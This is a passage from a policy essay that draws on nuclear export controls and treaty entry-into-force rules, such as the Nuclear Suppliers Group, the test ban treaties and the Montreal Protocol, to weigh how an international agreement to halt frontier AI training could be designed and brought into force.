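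The exemption has a reasonable defence, because it brought more Indian reactors under inspection and India's exports under common rules. But it gave India much of the commercial reward for joining the treaty without requiring it to join or give up its weapons. Other countries outside the treaty could conclude that a large enough market can substitute for joining.

India then asked to become a participant. It notified the IAEA on 9 May 2016 that it would follow the guidelines, and Pakistan did the same nine days later. Washington and Moscow supported India, according to Gheorghe, while China opposed it and favoured Pakistan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) attributes the failure of both applications to the two countries being outside the treaty. Treaty membership is formally only one factor for the Group to consider, but the Group decides by consensus,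 so one objection is enough to block an applicant. The Group has admitted no one since Serbia in April 2013.

### Collusion between two superpowers

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine two explanations of why the superpowers began cooperating against proliferation. In the first, the treaty is a grand bargain that most states accept because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. In the second, it is a cartel through which powerful states keep others down. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither would be enough alone. A few states want the bomb whatever the bargain offers, so the superpowers have to stop them, which is practical only if most other states comply voluntarily. Those states comply partly because they expect the superpowers to restrain their neighbours.

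The two conditions interact, because two enforcers are enough only when few states need coercion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a working regime is worth 20 units of effort to each superpower and that stopping one determined state takes 4. If six states want the bomb regardless, stopping them takes 24, which is too much for one superpower but not for two that contribute 12 each. If thirty states want it regardless, each superpower would have to contribute 60, and neither would act.

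The superpowers colluded only partly to share the burden. A superpower that restrained its own allies while its rival armed others would weaken itself, so each needed the other to act too. Coe and Vaynman think that the United States learned from France, and the Soviet Union from China, how troublesome nuclear-armed allies could be. They use a formal model, archival records of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and a data set of how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

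Historians disagree more about why the superpowers cooperated on the treaty than about whether they did. Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews, emphasizes Soviet worries about West Germany and the Soviet Union's achievement of rough nuclear parity, which made both sides want a stable Europe. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the treaty's negotiation from 1958 to 1970, rejects explanations based on superpower dominance or détente. Macdonald, also in the forum, asks whether China would collude with Washington as Moscow did. That is the main uncertainty in applying the theory to AI, since an American–Chinese halt would need the same kind of cooperation.

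### Rivalry and the market

Gheorghe argues that nuclear suppliers compete for market share by relaxing their terms, and that only great powers can force them into a cartel. This is easiest when there is only one great power. With two, it depends on how bitter their rivalry is, and with several it becomes harder because each can free ride on the others' efforts.

She tested this against the origins of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and with case studies of India, South Korea and Romania. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, seven did so from 1945 to 1974, when the superpowers were most hostile and no cartel existed. Two more did so from 1975 to 1990. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea built nuclear weapons and South Africa disarmed. The rate of new nuclear states fell from about 2.3 per decade in the first period to 1.3 in the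 second and 0.4 in the third.

These dates fit the theory, but also other explanations. The treaty took effect in 1970, and the states with the strongest motives and the most capable industries may have gone first. The Group was also dormant for most of the second period. If written rules and private pressure were enough to slow proliferation in those years, the Group's size cannot have mattered much. Romania fits her argument only in part. Canada and France sold it reactors and plutonium-handling equipment before tighter rules blocked further purchases, but it dropped its weapons ambitions only after a revolution removed Ceaușescu in 1989.

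Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, support Gheorghe on one point. They find that the rivalry between two blocs gave holdouts room to evade pressure, and that non-proliferation efforts grew stronger after the Soviet collapse. This complicates Coe and Vaynman's account, in which the same two rivals made the regime possible. Two powers may be enough to create a regime but still leave gaps that a single dominant power could close.

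Gheorghe expects renewed rivalry among the United States, Russia and China to weaken the cartel and sharply increase proliferation. Her main example is Saudi Arabia, which bought a research reactor from Argentina and invited competing bids for power plants. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 brief, also warns that rivalry is eroding the regime. No new state is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon since Gheorghe's article appeared, though seven years is a short time in which to test her prediction.

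### How much credit the club deserves

A little over thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, and ten of them succeeded. The suppliers cannot take credit for the restraint of the roughly 160 others, many of which lacked both the money and the desire. The question is how much the suppliers did to stop the twenty or so that explored nuclear weapons but did not succeed.

Some of those states saw no need for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s who called a bomb "stupid" because Brazil faced no threats. His remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the Brazilian navy was secretly developing uranium enrichment at the time. But Brazil and Argentina gave up their programmes mainly because their rivalry eased and civilians replaced military rulers, not because sellers refused to supply them.

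Alliances explain some other cases of restraint. Bell et al. (2023) cite research crediting American pressure for ending nuclear weapons programmes in West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan. Sweden was not a formal ally, but the other three depended on American protection and could have lost it. The United States could have applied most of this pressure without a supplier group, although it would have worked less well if another country had been ready to sell them nuclear technology.

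The treaty's contribution is harder to see. Inspections let a government show its neighbours that it is not building a bomb, and give other countries grounds to act when it hides something, but they did not stop Iraq or Libya from starting programmes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made programmes slower and more expensive, and denied buyers the easiest route, ordering a reprocessing or enrichment plant from abroad. Gheorghe thinks many of the twelve states that were seeking or held a near-weapons capability in the late 1970s would have gone further without the group. But she does not examine why states want the bomb, so her evidence cannot show how many lost interest for other reasons.

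I think few states have nuclear weapons mainly because few wanted them, and alliances explain much of the restraint among rich states that could have built them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group probably decided only a few cases by itself, though it delayed several others. A supplier group for AI might have to do more, because far more governments want advanced AI than ever wanted nuclear weapons.

### Why seven was enough, and what growth cost

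Seven governments could write the Nuclear Suppliers Group's first rules because they included the main competing sellers and the two powers able to discipline them. They did not need to include every country that might one day export nuclear technology. The four nuclear powers among them did not have to disarm, because the group aimed only to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. A regime against superintelligence could not exempt its founders in this way.

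The seven founding members were enough only while buyers had to buy whole plants from them. As more countries became able to make or re-export the equipment, the group had to recruit them or buyers would go elsewhere. China's membership closed a large gap in the rules, but it also gave Beijing a veto.

When decisions require consensus, each new member makes agreement less likely. If each government has an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, all members will agree 93 per cent of the time in a group of seven and 62 per cent of the time in a group of 48. Real objections are not independent, and small states often give way, as they did over India in 2008. A great power can hold out indefinitely, so the present deadlock may depend more on which states joined than on how many did.

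The Group can extend its rules without adding vetoes because any state can write to the IAEA and promise to follow the guidelines. Israel, India, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates have done so, but this gives them no vote, and nobody in the Group checks whether they comply. A chip club could invite importers and transit states to make the same kind of promise and keep decisions among the five or six governments that control production. States left out would probably resent this, since non-participants have long complained that the nuclear suppliers impose requirements on them without consulting them.

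## Small clubs, universal treaties and entry-into-force rules

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven governments, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty was open to nearly every state from the start. Designers of an AI restraint regime face a similar choice between a minilateral agreement, which has a few chosen members, and a universal one, which aims to include every state. Since many agreements begin small and grow, their founders also need an entry-into-force rule. By setting how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty binds anyone, this rule determines who can start or block the regime.

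### The case for few members

After 1945 the United States favoured wide membership. Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, notes that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund set requirements for joining that poor and weak states could meet. Interest in smaller groups grew as worldwide talks on trade and climate stalled. The journalist Moisés Naím proposed inviting "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". In *Minilateralism*, he put this "magic number" at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 per cent of emissions, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation.

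Small groups bargain faster. Two states have one bilateral relationship between them, 20 states have 190 relationships, and 190 states have 17,955. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, adds that a small group needs fewer side deals and can talk away from the press, which gives negotiators less reason to posture. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, two weeks of negotiation among all the parties produced no treaty, and then a few leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, agreed on a short accord.

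Members of a small group can also watch one another more closely. Two states in a pact can each study the other's data centres and respond directly to cheating, while in a group of 190 most would leave this to somebody else. A narrow forum may also suit rivals because, as Patrick (2015) points out in *The New "New Multilateralism"*, it lets governments cooperate on one subject while they quarrel about others.

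But limiting talks to fewer countries does not change what those countries want. Falkner observes that the Copenhagen accord succeeded because it avoided the hardest question, how to divide the emissions cuts. Patrick judges that the Major Economies Forum, which brought together the 17 largest emitters, had achieved almost nothing as a body. The world trade system grew from 23 countries to 161, but it offered members lower tariffs that outsiders did not get. Climate talks mainly divide burdens, and so would talks on an AI halt.

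Naím's test also suits climate change better than frontier AI. Warming depends on total emissions, so a group responsible for 75 per cent of them can do most of what is needed to slow it. But if a group with 75 per cent of the world's AI chips halted its own training, outsiders could still have enough chips for dozens of frontier runs.

### What universality adds

The strongest practical argument for universal membership is that if every state has promised to refuse banned training, a company has nowhere to move it legally. Universal consent would also settle the legal doubts about acting against non-members. When Naím's essay appeared, Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) criticized the discussion for almost entirely ignoring legality.

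There is also a moral argument for wide participation. People in every country would suffer from a loss of control over superintelligence, and rules against it would restrict people in countries that had no part in creating the danger. Krisch (2013), in *From consent to consultation*, finds that governments increasingly make decisions in small informal groups, and that representing and consulting the others partly makes up for their missing consent. Falkner distinguishes the legitimacy an institution gains by including people fairly from the legitimacy it gains by getting results, and the two can conflict. He discusses a proposal for a climate council of 8 to 23 states, chosen from the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable. Including the vulnerable states would make the council fairer, but would also bring in the disagreements that had already blocked the larger talks.

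Universal talks have another advantage over small ones. Patrick notes that diplomats in a body such as the UN can trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. A developing country might accept chip inspections in return for development aid, which a forum limited to AI could not easily offer.

Treaties often gain wide membership at the expense of strength. According to a column on VoxEU, Scott Barrett's 1994 model predicts that environmental agreements will be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett explains that free riding can persist even when everyone has signed, because the signatories promise too little. A shallow climate treaty still cuts some emissions, but a shallow treaty against superintelligence, under which each state slows down slightly, might prevent nothing.

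### Protecting the first to join

The 20 per cent rule for a middle-power coalition is a minimum-participation clause, which spares the first states to ratify the disadvantages of restraint while they wait for the others.

The clause also changes what a state gains by refusing to ratify. Suppose a treaty binds neither state in the earlier two-state prisoner's dilemma until both have ratified. A state that refuses now gets 1 instead of 12, because its rival remains free to race. A state that ratifies gets 10 if the other does too, and loses nothing if it doesn't. Ratifying is therefore the better choice, but each state will again be tempted to cheat once the treaty takes effect, so the treaty still needs inspectors.

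In larger groups, the clause works only if members would abandon restraint when too few join. Barrett stresses that states renegotiate, so a threat that hurts those who make it may not be credible. The table shows what happens when one expected member refuses in the first ten-state example, where each state that practises restraint loses 3 and gives everyone 1.

| Ratifications required | Each member nets if all of them join | Each remaining member nets by going ahead without the refuser | The refuser then gets |
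|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 9 |

If a treaty needs ten participants and one state stays out, the other nine would still gain by rewriting the rule and proceeding. The tenth state can foresee this, so it stays out and gets a payoff of 9. If the threshold is four and one state stays out, the remaining three would only break even and have no reason to continue, so each of the four knows that the treaty depends on it. A high threshold therefore cannot by itself produce a large coalition when benefits are additive.

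A weakest-link problem reverses this result. Nine states would lose by going ahead without the tenth, so the treaty needs to require all ten, and their threat to abandon it if one stays out is credible. But this requirement also gives each state a veto, and with it the bargaining power that Olson described.

Such a veto arose by accident under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. To take effect, the protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with about 36 per cent, rejected the treaty in 2001, the rest could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which had about 17 per cent. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

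### Three rules and their results

Governments have used very different rules for treaties on nuclear tests and the ozone layer.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | When it took effect | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | After two months | France and China never joined |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Any 11 parties with two thirds of world consumption | On schedule, in January 1989 | None since 2009 |
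| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force | Nine of the 44 had not ratified by the end of 2025 |

#### The Partial Test Ban

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Three governments negotiated the final text in Moscow in under two weeks. They moved that quickly partly because they left out underground tests. Banning those would have required agreement on inspections in Soviet territory. The treaty needed only the three governments' ratifications to enter into force, and about a hundred other states signed within months.

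France had already tested a bomb and refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, the year after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing, and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. During the Moscow talks, President Kennedy had his negotiator ask whether the Soviet Union might help stop China's programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

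The treaty still largely achieved its environmental purpose. Radioactive fallout adds up across tests, and less than a tenth of the total explosive yield of all atmospheric tests came after 1963, so leaving out two determined states was tolerable. The treaty did much less for arms control, since the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before it, mostly underground.

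The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a good precedent for starting an AI agreement quickly with the states that matter most. It is a poor precedent for a ban on superintelligence, because France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere, and such a ban has to prevent any state from doing the equivalent. China was not yet a nuclear power when the treaty was signed, so a list of capable states drawn up that day would have missed it.

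#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. To take effect, it needed a set number of ratifications covering a set share of world consumption of these chemicals. The United States and the European Community each accounted for between a quarter and a third of that consumption, so the treaty could hardly take effect unless both ratified it. Smaller consumers such as Japan had no veto, but a threshold of 90 per cent would have given one to any country with more than a tenth of world consumption.

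The Montreal Protocol's entry-into-force rule succeeded partly because the countries that consumed the most CFCs had reasons to ratify. The American government estimated that the United States would benefit from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, which made the country a privileged group of one in Olson's sense. Chemical companies also expected to sell substitutes. When the protocol took effect, its parties accounted for more than 80 per cent of world consumption.

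It was far from universal, though. Only fourteen developing countries were parties by 1989, according to a history of the negotiations that Kahler cites. China and India had not joined, and their growing demand for refrigerators could have undone much of the reduction.

The Montreal Protocol brought in the remaining countries by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members and, from 1990, by paying developing countries' costs of compliance through a fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 2009 the protocol became the first UN treaty that every UN member had ratified.

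Sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, which makes threats to use them doubtful. Barrett argues that states believed the threat of trade restrictions because members had a selfish reason to carry it out. Without the restrictions, leakage would have cancelled their own cuts. Once enough important markets had joined, each remaining state did better by joining too. Barrett calls this choice a coordination game, although cutting the chemicals remained a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the payments mattered because it is unfair to punish a poor country for failing to solve a problem it has little interest in solving.

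He also argues that keeping states in a treaty is harder than making them comply. The largest breach a treaty needs to deter is behaving like a non-member, so a penalty big enough to prevent that will also prevent smaller breaches. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties implied that they would restrict its trade, and this was enough. The argument applies to AI only if members can detect breaches. A state that trained a model in secret could gain most of the advantage of leaving openly, with no penalty until others found out.

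An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and payments. Members already limiting their own purchases of AI chips would have a reason to keep those chips from outsiders, as Montreal's members did with CFCs. Nordhaus's climate club relies on a broader tariff, which members would find harder to justify. But Falkner points out that nobody challenged Montreal's restrictions under world trade rules partly because all the major economies had accepted the treaty. A club without the United States or China could expect a challenge or retaliation.

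The two-thirds rule does not suit a weakest-link problem. The ozone layer could tolerate a third of consumption outside the treaty for a few years, but a third of the world's AI compute is about 6.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for 67 clusters of 100,000. Countries could also take two decades to join the ozone treaty, but a state that joined an AI treaty after building a superintelligence would be too late.

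#### The Comprehensive Test Ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only after all 44 states it names have ratified it. The negotiators chose states that had taken part in the final talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, Russia and China in particular wanted the treaty to bind India, Pakistan and Israel before it bound them.

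India objected strongly to a clause that put pressure on it to accept a treaty it had rejected. It never signed, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Pakistan tested its own later that month. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. China signed but has not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, arguing that this put it on the same footing as the United States. The other four of the nine are Egypt, Iran, Israel and North Korea. Nearly 180 states have ratified, but the treaty cannot enter into force until these nine do.

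As its supporters wanted, the rule ensures that no nuclear power has to give up testing for good while a rival remains free to test. But it also gives each of the 44 named states a veto. If each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, all 44 would ratify only about 10 per cent of the time. In practice their decisions are not independent, which may lower the odds further, because each reluctant state can justify holding out by pointing to another.

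Many of the vetoes were also unnecessary. Bangladesh, Peru and Vietnam are on the list because they have research reactors, although none of them seemed likely to test a bomb. All three have ratified, but any of them could have blocked the treaty by not ratifying. Saudi Arabia, which has since shown more interest in sensitive nuclear technology, is not on the list. A fixed list in an AI treaty would go out of date sooner, because the number of capable states could grow within a few years.

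The test ban treaty has had some effect without being in force. Its organisation runs a worldwide network of seismic and other monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. This shows that states can build the means of verification before they accept the restraint. Between 1999 and 2025, North Korea was the only state confirmed to have tested a nuclear weapon. The treaty does not fully explain this, because other governments had their own reasons to stop, such as computer simulations that replaced some tests.

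### Who must join an AI treaty first

The 2025 review *International Agreements on AI Safety* compares earlier proposals and adds its own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". Under this treaty, national AI safety institutes would set a training threshold and test models above it during development. Auditors would check each developer's security and risk management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to enforce a pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

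The review states that the treaty would have to include the United States and China to be effective, but it proposes no entry-into-force rule. Among the proposals it covers, PauseAI's also prioritizes those two countries, followed by the European Union. Others describe treaties for many states without saying which must come first. Some of the researchers the review cites doubt that any treaty is feasible soon and prefer to build on existing voluntary initiatives.

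Because the treaty's pause is conditional, joining is a smaller commitment than agreeing to a halt, and more governments might ratify. The hard decision comes later, when an institute finds that its own country's best model is too dangerous. Other members might have to trust that result, since the institute may be the only one with enough access to the model. China had no official national institute when the review appeared, although five Chinese organisations did similar work. The condition would therefore have little effect until the two countries that matter most recognised each other's tests.

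The threshold affects how many others must take part early. The proposals in the review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take under two days to pass the lowest threshold and about 50 years to pass the highest. A regime with the lowest threshold would have to regulate universities and small companies in a great many countries almost at once.

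A rule based on shares of compute would also fit badly. Suppose an AI treaty took effect once states with two thirds of AI compute had ratified. The United States has about 72 per cent, so it could meet the condition alone, and no group of states could meet it without the United States. To make China's ratification necessary, the threshold would have to be above 90 per cent. The two powers together have only about 82 per cent, so the treaty would then also need ratification by states with almost half of the remaining compute.

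Naming the two states is simpler. Each additional named state would improve coverage but could also block the treaty. If every named state had an independent 80 per cent chance of ratifying, a rule naming two would have a 64 per cent chance of being met. Also naming Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would reduce that to 26 per cent. Those four suppliers could instead promise export controls in a separate agreement, so that one refusal would weaken the halt but not prevent it. The middle powers' 20 per cent rule names no states, so their treaty could take effect without either of the two it most needs to restrain.

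Chatham House, a London research institute, doubts that the United States or China would accept an enforceable agreement now. It argues that the United States can regulate its own companies whenever it chooses, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. It thinks a serious system may emerge only after a crisis. If so, governments would benefit from having a text and an entry-into-force rule ready beforehand.

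### What the United Nations has set up

The UN runs the most inclusive process so far. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and prepare an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI.

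The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The vote illustrates a limit of universality for a restraint regime, since a large majority can create an institution but cannot make the leading AI power cooperate with it. Neither body can set a training threshold, inspect a data centre or penalise a state. Chatham House says consensus procedures at the UN also risk reducing agreements to what the least willing states will accept.

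The panel could still affect how many states are willing to join a later treaty. The review of AI agreements cites research that treats shared scientific understanding as a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. A report from experts chosen by the whole Assembly might convince governments of the danger even if they would distrust an American or Chinese assessment.

Ozone diplomacy also began with a convention, adopted in 1985, that committed its members to research and cooperation without limiting any chemical. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The review describes a framework convention followed by detailed protocols as one option for AI. A framework convention does not guarantee a strong protocol, however. The 1992 climate convention, for example, led to the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified.

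### Starting small and opening to all

Naím answers complaints about exclusion by proposing that a small group's agreement be open to any country that accepts its rules. Patrick gives two examples. The United States and a few like-minded countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and let other countries join if they endorsed its principles. The Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, had 36 members by 2015 and publicly names countries that do not cooperate.

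Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that states should join a regime one after another, in an order based on their preferences, so that the keenest can write demanding rules before the reluctant have a say. This greatly eases the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments. They tested the idea on the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

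For AI, this advice clashes with the need to restrain the most capable states first. The keenest governments could adopt strict rules, but their group might include no frontier developer. The most capable states could act at once but would probably write rules that suited themselves, as the three powers did in 1963 when they kept the right to test underground. The ozone negotiators were luckier because the United States was both a leading consumer and one of the governments pressing for cuts.

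A treaty could partly avoid this choice by using different entry rules for different duties. Reporting, chip tracking and inspections could begin once a few states had ratified. The halt would begin only after the United States and China had joined, along with any other state that could reach the forbidden level during the halt. Early members would not have to stop training while their main rivals continued, and inspectors could gain experience, as the test-ban organisation has done. Some states might choose to stay at the first stage, so the early duties would have to be worthwhile even if the halt never came.

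The treaty would also need a way to enter into force if a required state did not ratify it. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's only remedy is to let the states that have ratified meet to discuss how to speed up the process, which they have been doing since 1999. An AI treaty could let its members waive the requirement for a named state after two years if they could restrain that state by other means. This would be reasonable for a country that depended on imported chips. If members waived the requirement for the United States or China, the treaty would enter into force but would not be effective.
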